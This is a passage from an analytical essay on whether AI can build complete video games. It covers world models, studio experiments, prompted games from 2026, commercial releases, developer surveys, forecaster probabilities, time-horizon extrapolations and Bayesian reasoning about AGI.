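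The second answer is to keep the parts that must be exact out of the network. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that recent benchmarks found significant weaknesses in video models' physics, especially in unfamiliar situations, and they leave the physics to explicit solvers. This would make a better game, but it means accepting much of Togelius's point. The picture also has to match the software behind it, which is a new problem. If a crate lands on a ledge in the physics engine but falls past it in the video, the player will appear to step onto empty air.

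A fair test would give a world model a rule that appears in no existing game, let people try to break the rule for ten minutes, and count how often the model failed to enforce it. Google DeepMind says visual details and objects are more likely to drift as a session gets longer or after several complicated edits, which is roughly what one would expect from Togelius's objection.

### Where the rules and the story come from

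World models count against the simplest version of the claim that making a whole game requires general intelligence. Graphics and physics depend closely on each other, and one network can now generate both after learning to do little more than continue a video. Genie 4 generates sound as well. No separate system has to match a splash to the stone that caused it. Under the scheme by Morris and colleagues, such a model would probably be classed as narrow, since predicting what happens next in a scene is a fairly well-defined task. The parts of a game can therefore fit together closely without a maker that understands all of them.

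But a scene that responds to the player isn't yet a game. Parker-Holder and Fruchter tested Genie 3 by having an AI agent pursue goals in its worlds, and they note that the model is "not aware of the agent's goal". The same is true of a conventional engine, but the game's scripts keep score and determine when the player has won. One sample prompt for Genie 4 describes a ski slope with coin-like targets. A model can draw the coins without counting how many the skier has collected. Displaying a changing score would also be hard, because Genie 4 often produces legible text only if the words were in the original description.

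Google gets some of the missing structure from its language models. In one of Project Genie's sample worlds, objects fight each other in a game of rock, paper, scissors, and a Gemini model acts as the referee. Mynavi News describes a more elaborate arrangement for Genie 4, in which Gemini 3.8 Flash breaks a goal into steps, checks the generated video to see whether each step has succeeded, and revises the plan when the player interferes. Gemini is the coordinator described in the argument about joined specialists, and it is again a broad language model.

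A 40-hour plot would need even more from the coordinator. It would have to keep track of who is alive and what the player knows, and decide when a chase has gone on long enough. The video model can't help much here, because the relevant events happened long before the earliest frame it can use. World models therefore leave fewer parts to join, but those that remain include the rules, the goals, the pacing and the long plot, which are also the parts that existing programs are worst at checking.

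Generating the game during play makes checking even harder. A studio can test a finished level repeatedly before release and fix the problems it finds, but a world model produces a slightly different level for every player. Yu and colleagues point out that console makers and age-rating boards assume they can inspect what players will see. They suggest filters and firm limits on what the model may generate, but a filter for violent images won't detect that the murderer in a detective story has changed since the previous chapter.

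The cost also continues for as long as people play. If an hour of generated video cost $1 in computing (a made-up price), a 40-hour game would cost $40 per player to run, which would use up most of the price of many games. A conventional game runs on a machine the player already owns. This may be one reason the first practical uses are early in development. The Tom's Guide article *Google just unveiled Genie 4 and it could change video games forever* quotes Google as saying that developers are trying visual styles and mechanics in Genie 4 "before writing a single line of engine code". A world that becomes incoherent after a minute may be good enough for that, since the team still has to build the real game.

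## Reports from people and companies making games with AI

Reports from people who make games cover things that controlled tests leave out, such as legal issues, paying customers and months of work. They are less systematic than the tests, which fix the task in advance and count the failures. Most of the people reporting also have something to sell, and they choose what to include.

### Keywords Studios and its 400 tools

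Keywords Studios is a contractor that works for 24 of the 25 most prominent games companies. In April 2023, three experienced developers at Electric Square, one of its studios, set out to make a game they could sell, with generative AI producing as much of it as possible. Peacock (2024), who runs the company's games AI work and observed the project, writes in *Project AVA* that the developers planned a fairly simple single-player 2D story game because they knew the tools were limited.

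Over six months, the team at Keywords Studios identified more than 400 tools and used the most promising. The tools couldn't write all the code or a good story, so the company added experts in every discipline until more than 20 people had contributed. In its *Full Year Results for the period to 31 December 2023* (2024), the company told investors that it had to bring in staff from seven studios because the tools were "unable to replace talent". Peacock says that AI failed to produce a significant share of the code or the planned art and sound. It was useful for concept art, story ideas and first drafts of dialogue, and ChatGPT helped experienced programmers learn Unreal Engine 4 quickly.

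The first text generated for Project AVA was shallow, according to Electric Square's studio head in *Serkan Hassan Discusses R&D Initiative, Project AVA* (Hassan, 2024). It improved partly because the tools got better and partly because the writers supplied more of their own original material. The artists kept a consistent style but struggled to correct a picture that was almost right, until newer tools let them change one element at a time. People also had to decide which line suited a character and which portrait to use.

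Hassan describes the game as fully playable. The team gave up on selling it because nobody could be sure who owned the copyright in the AI's output, so the lack of a commercial release isn't evidence that the game was bad. Keywords told investors in March 2024 that it wouldn't release the game to the public, but a month later Hassan said a free web version was coming. Without access to the game, outsiders can't judge its quality or see which parts AI made. Keywords hires out developers and sells AI-based tools, so the conclusion that experts get the best results by using AI could help it sell both.

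This was a serious attempt to combine specialised tools, and it relied on people to combine them. The team used tools from 2023, so most of its findings about their quality are out of date, but one problem Peacock noticed probably remains. The models kept changing during the project, so the same tool could give different results a few months later. That is a nuisance over six months and much worse over a production of several years, in which the last castle has to match the first. He suggests freezing the version of a model, though he admits the company is far from having good answers.

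### Four small games in a day

At a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany, four researchers tried to make working games in a day or less with as little human input as possible. They varied who made the design decisions and deliberately chose tools they weren't skilled in (Awiszus, Dockhorn and colleagues, *A Game in a Day*).

| Game | Model and software | Who designed it | Time | Result |
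|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Island Genesis* | Claude, PICO-8 | Mostly Claude | About 2 hours, ten rounds | Playable and at times engaging |
| *Island Genesis*, second version | Claude, Godot | Mostly Claude | About the same | Much worse |
| Copy of *SuperHotRoids* | GPT-4o, PICO-8 | The original game's creator | About 3 hours, 30 queries | Looked similar, but balance and mechanics needed work |
| *Webcam Island Builder* | Gemini 2.5 Flash, Pygame | One of the researchers | Working within an hour | Did what its designer wanted, with no score or way to lose |

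For *Island Genesis*, the researchers took the theme "islands" from a random generator and asked Claude for ideas. Claude suggested six and ranked them by how much buzz they would create. Its top choice was a game in which the player is a sinking volcanic island that has to save its last inhabitants. In the first version, the island sank, but nobody could play because the cursor didn't work. After that, a person played each version and commented on it, and Claude listed possible improvements, picked one and programmed it.

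This comes close to making a whole small game, although the testers did a small part of the design by suggesting fixes and improvements as well as reporting problems. They felt some ownership of the result, but Awiszus and colleagues compare this to how a tester or fan feels when someone has listened to their feedback.

The second version went worse, probably because Godot's high-resolution graphics required better pictures and the game was spread over many files, while the PICO-8 version was a single script. The researchers infer that larger games would also turn out worse. One attempt with each program is weak evidence, and coding agents have since become far better at using Godot, at least for small games.

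The researchers chose a recent game to copy so that GPT-4o was unlikely to have seen its code. The model worked from a description, screenshots and corrections, and reproduced the basic play, the menu and the high-score screen. So a model can imitate a game without having memorised it. The researchers didn't publish the copy, to avoid infringing the original developer's copyright.

They found the games surprisingly "good enough", but they were judging their own work, and no outside players rated it.

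### Games prompted in the summer of 2026

A year later, people were posting much more impressive games on X. *Claude Opus 5 pushes prompt-to-game AI* (Kobsik, 2026) describes a shooter, a submarine game, a kart racer and a *Minecraft* clone, each reportedly made from a single prompt. The shooter's creator, Matt Shumer, says it uses no image or 3D model files from elsewhere. Claude Opus 5 wrote the physics, the controls and the code that generates shapes and textures while the game runs. It also made the music for the submarine game.

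These games therefore don't combine specialised generators. In 2023 a studio searched through 400 tools, and three years later one language model was doing the work of a programmer, modeller and texture artist by writing code. That supports the prediction that a broad model will make a whole game before anyone perfects a set of narrow ones. Making assets with code probably works better for grass, terrain and vehicles than for convincing human faces or voice acting, which are much harder to write as formulas.

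The *Minecraft* clone has an endless world, 15 kinds of landscape and two modes of play. Its creator says the build used 25 million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). At an assumed average price of $5 per million, that would cost $125, which is very little for a working prototype. But "a single prompt" describes only what the person typed at the end, and they may have written it after several other prompts failed. Axios reports that many of the games are tied to the "Gauntlet Loop", a prompting workflow that Shumer had developed a few weeks earlier, and that the extra turns an original game needs can be expensive.

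Shumer published his prompt and source code, so anyone can run the shooter and check whether it depends on outside files. Willison (2026), in *One-shotting a Raccoon Heist game using Claude Fable 5*, also published a playable game and its code. But outsiders can't see how many failures went unposted. Kobsik points out that the demos have no standard tasks, rating scale, or limit on how many attempts each model gets. Shumer also invests in AI, so he has a financial interest in people being impressed.

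The criticism that these games are copies is partly correct, and their creators hardly deny it, using titles such as "Modern Claudefare". Copying also makes the job much easier, because the original game's designers have already found out which weapons, maps and rules people enjoy. Willison's game is harder to dismiss as a copy. He gave Claude Fable 5 a 2022 tweet containing a game concept written by the older model GPT-3, and he thought it did "a pretty good job" of building it. The game is about a raccoon burglary and isn't a remake of a famous game, though its rules may still be familiar.

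A researcher at METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 write text-only versions of two existing games, with only their core rules. The researcher guessed that an experienced engineer would need a few months to make the full games. After playing each version for about two hours, the researcher judged both mostly playable but very rough, with many features missing or broken. This is one person's opinion, but two hours of play can reveal faults that a short video hides.

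The AI researcher Ethan Mollick used Claude Fable 5 to make three games. The model can also play some games. The Shortcut's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5* reports that it completed a run of *Slay the Spire*, which is an exception to the claim that language models can write games but not play them. But *Slay the Spire* is a card game that waits for the player's move, so the run is only weak evidence that the model could test a shooter.

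### Games that people paid for

*Slotbound*, released on Steam on 13 November 2026, is the clearest commercial success so far. The player spins a slot machine to recruit and improve units, which then fight by themselves. The developer, who works alone and had never released a game, claimed 50,000 sales and more than $356,000 in the first 48 hours, according to MeinMMO's *Er verdiente 324.000 Euro in nur 2 Tagen* (2026). GamesRadar+'s *A solo developer's first game made $1.3 million on Steam* reports over 200,000 copies sold after a week, nearly $1.33 million in revenue before the store's share, and 91% positive reviews.

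Accounts differ on how much AI contributed to *Slotbound*. MeinMMO says the developer used AI to make it without any knowledge of game development. According to GamesRadar+, the developer says that AI did much of the coding and art, but that most of the work was design, testing and balance. If so, a person did the jobs that are hardest according to the case for general competence, and the game shows that AI can remove the need for a programmer and an artist, but not that it can replace the designer.

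Anyone can look up a game's reviews and player numbers on Steam, but readers have to rely on the developer's account of how much of the work AI did. Many players dislike AI-made games, so a developer has a reason to emphasise the human share. A news site has a reason to emphasise the AI's share, because a beginner getting rich with AI makes a better story.

Games advertised as almost entirely AI-made have been less convincing. The developer of *Codex Mortis* promoted it as the first fully playable game made 100% with AI. Claude Code wrote the code, including the animation effects, and ChatGPT made the art, but PC Gamer notes that the process was more complicated than typing in an idea. Only a demo was available when the article appeared, and it looked muddy and closely resembled the hit *Vampire Survivors*. The claim was also part of the marketing, since the trailer shows a sorcerer destroying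 a demon labelled "AI antis".

Another such game, *Kryonull*, went on sale for $100. PC Gamer's *Alright, who's the joker trying to charge $100 on Steam* recommends two other short science-fiction games instead, one of them free. GamesRadar+'s *After 25% positive Steam reviews, Soulslike dev realizes people hate AI slop* reports that in August 2026 the developer of an action game in the style of *Dark Souls* conceded that players could fairly conclude the game lacked effort. A score like that 25% reflects both the quality of the game and disapproval of AI. *Slotbound*'s 91% suggests that a game people enjoy can still get good reviews despite that disapproval.

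We also can't learn much from one hit without knowing the number of attempts. McFerran (2026) reports in *'Shame on Developers Who Use It'* that almost half of the games released on Steam in October 2026 used generative AI, compared with 1.7% in January 2024. If 1,000 such games came out in a month (a made-up figure) and one of them sold like *Slotbound*, the success rate would be 0.1%. Most games made without AI fail too, so only a comparison between similar developers who do and don't use AI could show whether it improves or worsens the odds.

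Game stores are struggling to handle the number of new games. Itch.io, an open marketplace for small games, said in October that the number of new game pages per day had doubled in two months, according to GamesRadar+'s *Publisher shakes fist at Valve for delaying their game*. Valve, which owns Steam, has cancelled its February festival of upcoming games to work on its systems, and GamesRadar+'s *Devs of Fire Emblem-like RPG say Valve's screwups cost them 98%* reports that Valve admits it can't handle the volume. Several publishers blame AI for their delayed launches. They may be right, but nobody has measured how much of the backlog comes from AI-made games. If AI is the main cause, it has made it easy to produce something that can go on sale, but players still have to find out which games are worth having.

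### What studios hand over

Established studios use AI more narrowly. *2026 State of the Game Industry*, the annual survey by the organisers of the Game Developers Conference, covers more than 2,300 people who work in games, 36% of whom use generative AI in their jobs. The last column of the table is each task's share multiplied by that 36%.

| Task | Share of AI users | Share of all respondents |
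|---|---|---|
| Research and brainstorming | 81% | 29% |
| Help with code | 47% | 17% |
| Prototyping | 35% | 13% |
| Testing and debugging | 22% | 8% |
| Generating art, sound and other assets | 19% | 7% |
| Procedural generation | 10% | 4% |
| Features that players see | 5% | 2% |

AI thus mostly helps with peripheral tasks. The survey includes managers, marketers and investors, who wouldn't be making assets anyway. They use AI more than studio staff do (58% at publishers, support companies and marketing firms, 30% at studios), so the low figure for assets doesn't mean that artists have tried the generators and rejected them. More than half of the respondents live in the United States, and only about 1% in China. The survey came out in January 2026, before the models used in that summer's demos.

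A second survey even found a decline. Outlook Respawn's *AI in video games* reports that 24% of developers used generative AI in late 2024, and that the share then rose 12 points and fell seven, which would leave it at about 29% in early 2026. That is well below the half of October's Steam releases that used AI, but the Steam figure counts games, not developers. A game can count even if only one person used AI on it, and many of the new releases probably come from beginners whom an industry survey would not reach.

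The best-known report of AI replacing designers concerns King, the Microsoft-owned maker of *Candy Crush*. King was preparing to cut about 200 jobs in July 2025. According to MobileGamer.biz's *Laid off King staff set to be replaced by the AI tools*, anonymous employees said that most of level design had been "wiped" and that AI tools were replacing the people who had spent months building those tools. They said the same of the staff who write the games' text. King had earlier called its level-design AI "a co-pilot for designing", in an interview quoted in GameFromScratch's *Candy Crush Developer King Announce Layoffs* (2025). It expected the tool to improve as designers used it.

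Both accounts could be true, since a tool that makes designers faster also lets a company employ fewer of them. If the argument for specialists is right, AI tools should succeed at King, because its puzzle games need a steady supply of new levels under rules that rarely change, and a program can play each level many times to estimate its difficulty. But the evidence comes from people who were losing their jobs, and neither King nor Microsoft commented. MobileGamer.biz's sources had earlier said the cuts fell mostly on middle managers, writers and interface designers. Nobody has published figures on how many levels the tools now make without a designer, or on whether players like those levels as much as the ones designers make.

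Companies don't seem to explicitly blame layoffs on AI often. Among GDC survey respondents affected by layoffs, 6% said their company had given automation or AI as a reason, while 43% said restructuring. But companies choose which reasons to give, and "restructuring" can include replacing people with software.

Individuals also have reasons to misreport their use of AI. More than half of the respondents think generative AI is bad for the industry, and one designer wrote, "I don't tell anyone how I use AI, for fear of backlash." An artist in Ukraine who calls AI theft uses it anyway to avoid being fired. Surveys may therefore understate use, especially for art and writing, where opposition is strongest. Companies also have a reason to understate their use when speaking to players, but a reason to exaggerate it when raising money. The claim that AI had "zero part" in *Grand Theft Auto VI* covers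 only the creative process, so AI may still have been used in testing or office work.

A developer could settle most of these doubts about a single game by publishing every prompt, the abandoned versions and a log of the hours people spent on it. Shumer and Willison published part of such a record for small demos. No comparable record is public for *Slotbound*. One would show how much of the design, testing and balancing a person did.

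## What forecasters expect and what an AI-made game would show

Anyone who forecasts AI-made games has to decide how good the game must be and how much a person may help. Developers' own accounts often leave both vague. Forecasters have set these two requirements very differently, so one who gives a high probability and another who gives a low one may not disagree.

### Ajeya Cotra's two predictions

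Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress on the blog Planned Obsolescence, made two predictions about game design in January 2026 for the end of that year. She gave AI an 80% chance of turning a one-paragraph request into a visual novel (an illustrated story in which the player makes choices) with at least two hours of play. The game only had to match the trashiest working visual novels on Steam with at least dozens of buyers.

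She gave a 20% chance to something much better. This could be an original text adventure with ten hours of play, as good as *Counterfeit Monkey*, in which the player changes objects by removing letters from their names. Or it could be a visual novel clearly better than *Long Live the Queen*, in which a young princess tries to survive until her coronation. This harder forecast is mainly about writing, puzzles and staying consistent for ten hours, because neither kind of game needs physics, 3D graphics or fast controls.

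Cotra scored her predictions in August with a lot of help from two AI models, Fable and Sol. According to Planned Obsolescence (2026), both rated the easier prediction as probably met, based on visual novels on Steam whose developers advertise them as almost entirely AI-made. Cotra suspects that most of these took more human work than typing a paragraph. She still thinks a good general-purpose harness could now produce a game that meets her criteria, though she doesn't describe anyone trying it. The harder prediction was clearly still unmet.

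She rated game design "a bit ahead" of her expectations and estimated that, in general, AI was reaching milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. But she had chosen tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and such tasks are also easier for AI.

Her predictions about playing games matter for playtesting. Claude Opus 4.7 finished *Pokémon Red* in May 2026 after about 112,000 steps over several months, and a month later Fable finished *Pokémon FireRed* in about 50 hours. In the *Slay the Spire* card games, one project's agents, even with software built for the purpose, won 6 of 10 runs at the lowest difficulty and none of 21 at a slightly higher one. A tester with these abilities could confirm that a long game can be completed, but it would be a poor judge of whether the hardest setting is fair.

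### Indie, AA and AAA games

Users of the website Manifold bet play money on each other's questions. One question, *By 2029, will an AI be able to generate Video Games* (2023), is about games comparable to those of AA studios, the middle of the industry. A single AI system must accept any prompt and make a game in any genre that existed in 2023. The sample prompts include a multiplayer shooter in zero gravity and a puzzle game about perspective and time. The question's author has since confirmed that puzzle games count and that a world model could qualify.

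Traders disagree about whether the system may use an engine such as Unreal. One, an indie game developer, would allow it because most AA studios use other companies' engines, but would not allow ready-made 3D models or game templates. Another wants the AI to write its own graphics and physics code, since thousands of people built Unreal over decades. A system could satisfy the first trader years before it satisfied the second.

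In June 2026, Manifold traders put the AA question at 35% and a similar question about indie games at 71%. A system that can make AA games would presumably satisfy the indie question too, so these probabilities imply that if the indie question resolves yes, the chance that the AA question does too is about 35/71, or 49%. Only 45 people had traded on the indie question, though, compared with 134 on the AA question.

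The AA price has also moved a lot without a clear trend. It was 44% on Manifold in April 2025, 33% a month later, and 44% again in December. The market had only 31 traders in April and 32 in May, so the 11-point swing may reflect one person's bet more than any news about AI.

Ren and Khoja (2025), both of the Center for AI Safety, are much more confident. In *Predictions on AI (2026–2060)*, which adapts many of its questions from Manifold, they give a 75% chance that AI will be able to make AA-quality games without human help by the end of 2027. Their version is easier to satisfy because it doesn't require every genre. For AAA games, which they equate with hundreds to thousands of person-years of software development, they give a 70% chance by the end of 2029. The AAA forecast allows limited feedback and broad suggestions from people, so a system could pass while a person still did part of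 the design.

| Forecaster | Game | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, Planned Obsolescence | Two-hour visual novel of low quality | End of 2026 | 80% |
| Cotra, Planned Obsolescence | Excellent text adventure or visual novel | End of 2026 | 20% |
| Manifold traders | Indie games | 2029 | 71% |
| Manifold traders | AA games in any genre | 2029 | 35% |
| Ren and Khoja | AA games | End of 2027 | 75% |
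| Ren and Khoja | AAA games, with some human feedback | End of 2029 | 70% |

Other forecasts come without probabilities. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) briefly mention games in their scenario *AI 2027*. In the scenario's July 2027, people play polished games that took only a month to make and talk to lifelike characters in them, and a fictional AI company announces that it has achieved AGI. The scenario doesn't specify how much of the work on these games people did. In *ai will ship a aaa game autonomously*, daveshap extends a trend to predict that AI will make indie games by 2029 and AAA games with minimal human oversight by 2030.

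Matt Shumer, who made one of the demos of summer 2026, told Axios that AI will eventually create a full game as quickly as it builds a website. He imagines a small team directing its own agents to make a game as large as *Grand Theft Auto VI*, perhaps after persuading Rockstar to pay for the tokens. People would still come up with the idea and give the directions, so he is mainly predicting that a large game will need far fewer workers.

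Some earlier forecasts came too soon. Gizmodo's *In 2024, AI Will Spark an Indie Video Game Renaissance (and Nightmare)* predicted that within a year anyone would be able to make a game in half an hour and that the market would fill with them. Something like this has since happened, but about two years late. The annual State of AI Report expected a breakout hit built around interacting with generative AI, which is different from a game that AI makes. *2025 state of ai report and predictions* says there "wasn't even anything halfway decent" and marks that forecast as a failure.

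### Elon Musk's promises

In October 2025, Elon Musk promised that the game studio at his AI company xAI would "release a great AI-generated game before the end of next year" (VGC, *Elon Musk says his xAI company will release a 'great AI-generated game'*, 2025). He was replying to a clip of a war game generated by Grok Imagine, xAI's video tool. When asked a month later how long AI would need to fully automate game development, he said he thought it was "maybe three years away", which would be late 2028 (Pring, *Elon Musk believes AI will make a “whole video game” by 2029*, 2025).

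These two predictions can both come true, because a studio could release an AI-generated game that people helped to make. xAI evidently expected to need some human judgment. Gamewave's *Après avoir saccagé Twitter, Elon Musk promet un jeu entièrement généré* (2025) describes a job advertisement for a "video game tutor" who would train Grok to create game concepts, mechanics and systems. A third prediction is harder to reconcile with the other two. TweakTown's *Elon Musk says xAI will generate high-quality video games 'at scale'* (2026) reports that Musk expects high-quality games in 2027, generated in real time and customised for each player. If that happens, AI will be making whole games a year before his own predicted date.

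By early December 2026, xAI didn't appear to have released the promised game. In the spring, 24sata's *Musk je obećao xAI videoigru do kraja 2026* (2026) reported that the last of Musk's 11 co-founders had left and that Glen Schofield, who created the horror game *Dead Space*, considered the deadline completely unrealistic. SpaceX had bought xAI by then. In November, SpaceX disbanded the 60-person team behind Grok Imagine, although the tool remains available, according to IBTimes UK's *'Can't Beat Them, Rent to Them'* (2026). A shortage of computing power probably wasn't the main problem, since xAI's Memphis data centre reportedly used less than half its capacity in 2025.

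Тітаренко, in *Grok 4.6 написав 3D-шутер за 48 годин без допомоги людини*, reports a demo in which Grok 4.6 built a 3D shooter in 48 hours without human help. Jin (2026), in *Годы разработки и огромные команды уйдут в прошлое?*, describes another demo, a game in the style of *Grand Theft Auto* with very simple graphics that Grok 4.7 made from one prompt. Allan (2026), in *Forget GTA 6 (ahem)*, reports that Musk responded by promising that "photo-realistic and physics-precise games" would follow the release of a stronger coding model.

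In the latest demonstration, a model from Tesla and SpaceX played *Diablo IV* at the level of human players by watching continuous video and using the mouse and keyboard, according to kv.by's *Tesla и SpaceX представили ИИ-модель Groktimus*. Most models have reacted too slowly to test action games, so this one could help a game-maker if it works as well as the companies claim.

People can also bet on whether xAI will release a game before 2027. Solflare's *Will xAI release a video game before 2027?* defines a game loosely enough to include almost any interactive program, even one that runs in a browser. Bettors still lowered the chance of a release from about 43% in May 2026 (Octagon AI, 2026) to 25% in June. If xAI publishes one of its demos before the deadline, people who bet on a release could win even if Musk hasn't delivered the great game he promised.

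### What these numbers imply if a game requires AGI

Someone who believes that a certain kind of game requires AGI has to accept a limit on its probability:

P(game by date T) ≤ P(AGI by date T).

If AGI has a 40% chance of arriving by 2030, and no such game can exist without AGI, then the game has at most a 40% chance of existing by 2030. The true limit is a little lower because making the game takes time. A system that needs a year to make it, for example, must exist by 2029.

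The limit is most useful when the same forecaster has given both probabilities. In January 2026, Cotra gave a 10% chance that by the end of the year the leading AI company could fire all its technical staff and lose less than a quarter of its speed. She gave a 5% chance to an AI that surpasses the world's leading expert in every domain. Her 20% for an excellent text game is higher than either. At least half of that 20% must therefore cover futures without near-full automation of AI research, and at least three-quarters must cover futures without an AI that surpasses the leading expert in every domain. So she can't believe that the game requires either one. She could still believe that it requires AGI in a weaker sense, such as matching the median skilled adult at most cognitive tasks.

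Ren and Khoja's figures are closer together. They give a 65% chance that by the end of 2027 there will be a "drop-in" remote worker, an AI that joins a company like a new employee and completes big projects over weeks without help. They give a 75% chance that AI will be able to make AA games by the same date. Together, these figures imply at least a 10% chance that AI will then be able to make AA games but not do a remote worker's job.

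For Manifold, we have to take the probability of AGI from another forecasting site, Metaculus. In late July 2026, the median forecast there was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". A median date means a 50% chance by then, so the probability by the start of 2029 would be somewhat above 50% for weakly general AI and below 50% for the first general AI system.

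| Game question for 2029 | If it required weakly general AI (above 50%) | If it required the stronger system (below 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Indie games, 71% | The medians don't settle whether it breaks the limit | Breaks the limit |
| AA games, 35% | Within the limit | The medians don't settle whether it breaks the limit |

Taken together, forecasts on the two sites suggest that AI could make indie games without being general in the stronger sense. This is less surprising because the stronger Metaculus question also requires a robot to assemble a complicated model car, a skill a game studio doesn't need. The comparison also mixes fewer than 50 Manifold traders with well over a thousand Metaculus forecasters, so the same person may not hold both opinions.

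The Forecasting Research Institute used a much stricter definition of AGI. Its panel's median forecast was an 80% chance of AGI before 2100, with 2050 as the middle date if it does arrive. Multiplying these gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050, though survey medians don't combine exactly. If AI needed to be AGI in this sense to make AAA games, the chance of AI-made AAA games by 2050 could be no higher than about 40%, but Ren and Khoja put it at 70% by 2029. Anyone who accepts both numbers has to conclude that making AAA games doesn't require this kind of AGI.

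A game forecast that stays within the limit doesn't show whether making a whole game requires general intelligence. The 35% forecast for AA games could be low because those games need AGI, because traders expect specialised tools to improve slowly, or because "any genre" is a hard condition to meet.

### How long a task would AI have to manage?

METR measures AI systems by time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. Its estimate for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which it evaluated in March 2026, was at least 16 hours. The UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic have both put the doubling time of recent progress at about four months. If this rate continued, the number of months needed to reach a task of L hours would be

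4 × log₂(L / 16).

A person-year is about 2,000 hours, or 125 times 16 hours. Reaching that takes about seven doublings, or 28 months, which leads to July 2028. Reaching the two million hours in a 1,000-person-year game takes about 17 doublings, or 68 months, which leads to November 2031. The estimates of 10,000 to 29,000 person-years for *Grand Theft Auto VI* would add only another 13 to 19 months, because each doubling adds about as many hours as all the earlier ones combined.

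But the second calculation treats 1,000 person-years as one continuous task, which is longer than any task a human has ever done. Nobody at Rockstar can have worked on *Grand Theft Auto VI* for much longer than the eight or more years that development took. The relevant task length for a large game is therefore that of the longest piece a single worker has to do.

| Longest piece of work | Hours | Doublings | Months at 4 per doubling | Months at 7 per doubling |
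|---|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 40 | 1.3 | 5 | 9 |
| One person-year | 2,000 | 7.0 | 28 | 49 |
| Eight person-years | 16,000 | 10.0 | 40 | 70 |
| 1,000 person-years | 2,000,000 | 16.9 | 68 | 119 |

The last column uses the slower rate that METR found for 2019 to 2025. At the faster rate, if the whole game could be split into independent week-long jobs, agents would have been able to do half of them by August 2026. If it couldn't be split at all, the date would be late 2031. The two sides disagree about whether the work can be split, and the answer changes the date by more than five years.

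For defenders of joined specialists, the row for eight person-years is close to a worst case, because it describes a director who stays throughout the project, and good records could shorten even that job. Critics can answer that if a large game relies on thousands of small corrections that employees make without being told, dividing the work into separate jobs removes some of what made the game coherent.

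Dividing the work also adds the work of managing it. The ARC Prize Foundation hired 11 developers to make the 135 small puzzle games in its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. Its president, Gregory Kamradt, told Push to Talk that the project took far more effort to run than he expected. He mentions interviewing and motivating developers, firing some, changing how he paid them, and setting up a four-stage process of specification, internal testing, outside testing and approval. AI agents don't need interviews or pay, but something still has to write the specifications and check the results.

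Those checks matter a great deal at a 50% success rate. With 1,000 independent one-year pieces and one attempt at each, the chance that they all succeed is 0.5¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 10³⁰¹. With a perfect checker and up to 12 attempts at each piece, it rises to

(1 − 0.5¹²)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.78.

The average piece would need only two attempts. However, this assumes that each attempt has an independent 50% chance of success. If a model fails at a piece because it lacks some ability, it will probably fail all 12 times.

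METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so any extrapolation has an uncertain starting point. Cotra notes that the human times are for experts with little knowledge of the project. Someone who has spent three years on a game can do a job there much faster than a newcomer, so a person-year of a studio's work could correspond to more than a year on METR's scale. The tasks are also programming jobs. None of them includes deciding whether a boss fight is fun, and there is no reason to assume that AI's ability to judge this doubles every four months.

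### Chess, music and ARC-AGI-3

Douglas Hofstadter made a similar claim about chess. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), he speculated that no program devoted only to chess could beat everyone. He thought a program that could do so would be generally intelligent, and might say it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat the world champion in 1997.

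After Deep Blue won its first game against Garry Kasparov in 1996, Hofstadter told the *New York Times* that he used to think chess required thought and now realised that it didn't. He said Kasparov could still be a deep thinker, but a machine could bypass deep thought, as an aeroplane flies without flapping its wings. He had wrongly assumed that a task can only be done the way people do it.

In the same book, Hofstadter also argued that a program couldn't write beautiful music until it had emotions as complex as ours. In 1997, an audience at the University of Oregon heard a real piece by Bach, one by a human imitator and one by David Cope's composing program, and most of them took the program's piece for Bach's. This refutes only part of Hofstadter's claim, because imitating Bach is easier than being the first to write like him. Similarly, making a sequel to a game people already like is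 easier for a machine than inventing the original.

Chess supports the case for specialists, but its rules define exactly who has won, and a computer can examine millions of positions a second. A large video game has neither advantage. The nearest equivalent would be to generate thousands of games and let people pick the best. If one game in 1,000 were good (a made-up rate) and ten people each played every candidate for an hour, finding the good one would take 10,000 hours, or five person-years, which is feasible. For 40-hour games it would take 200 person-years if the testers finished them all, though they could reject most bad games much sooner. Luck and selection could replace some of the designer's judgment in a short game, but would work less well in a long one whose ending depends on its beginning.

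ARC-AGI-3 is a more recent precedent. Lukas Donkers, the first game developer to work on it, told Push to Talk that a saturated benchmark wouldn't mean we have AGI, but that an unsolved one means we can be very confident that we don't. In his view, any AGI could solve the benchmark, but other systems might too. People who say that making a whole game requires AGI are making the reverse claim, that only an AGI could do it.

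The foundation didn't change its position after GPT-6 Astra's high scores, and it didn't claim that the model was AGI. Kamradt had argued in the spring that smarter models need less of a harness and that an AGI wouldn't need one at all. By that standard, GPT-6 Astra still lacks something, because it gained 37 points from OpenAI's harness features. But he was willing to count features that a company offers to all its customers, since they have to work for many purposes. A game-making system that succeeded only with a harness full of game templates would fail both tests.

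Donkers himself expected that only a completely new paradigm would beat the benchmark, not a big AI lab spending money and computing power on it. A big lab came close to beating it within six months. Outsiders can't easily judge whether Astra's design counts as a new paradigm, but the episode is a reason to be cautious about inferring from current models' failures that present methods can't make a whole game.

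### How much a finished game should change someone's mind

Imagine that a company announces a large commercial game which people enjoy, and an independent audit confirms that AI made all of it. The effect on anyone's belief in AGI depends on how likely they thought such a game was without AGI. In Bayes' rule, the odds of AGI after the news equal the earlier odds multiplied by

P(game | AGI) / P(game | no AGI).

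The example below uses made-up numbers. Three people each start out thinking there is a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that an AGI exists by the date of the announcement. They also agree that if one does, the game has a 90% chance of appearing by then.

| View | P(game given no AGI) | Ratio | Belief in AGI after the news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only an AGI can make such a game | 0% | Infinite | 100% |
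| A narrower system could, but an AGI will probably do it first | 9% | 10 | 71% |
| Joined specialists can do it | 60% | 1.5 | 27% |

The same game makes one person certain and hardly moves another, and each of them is reasoning correctly from their own starting point.

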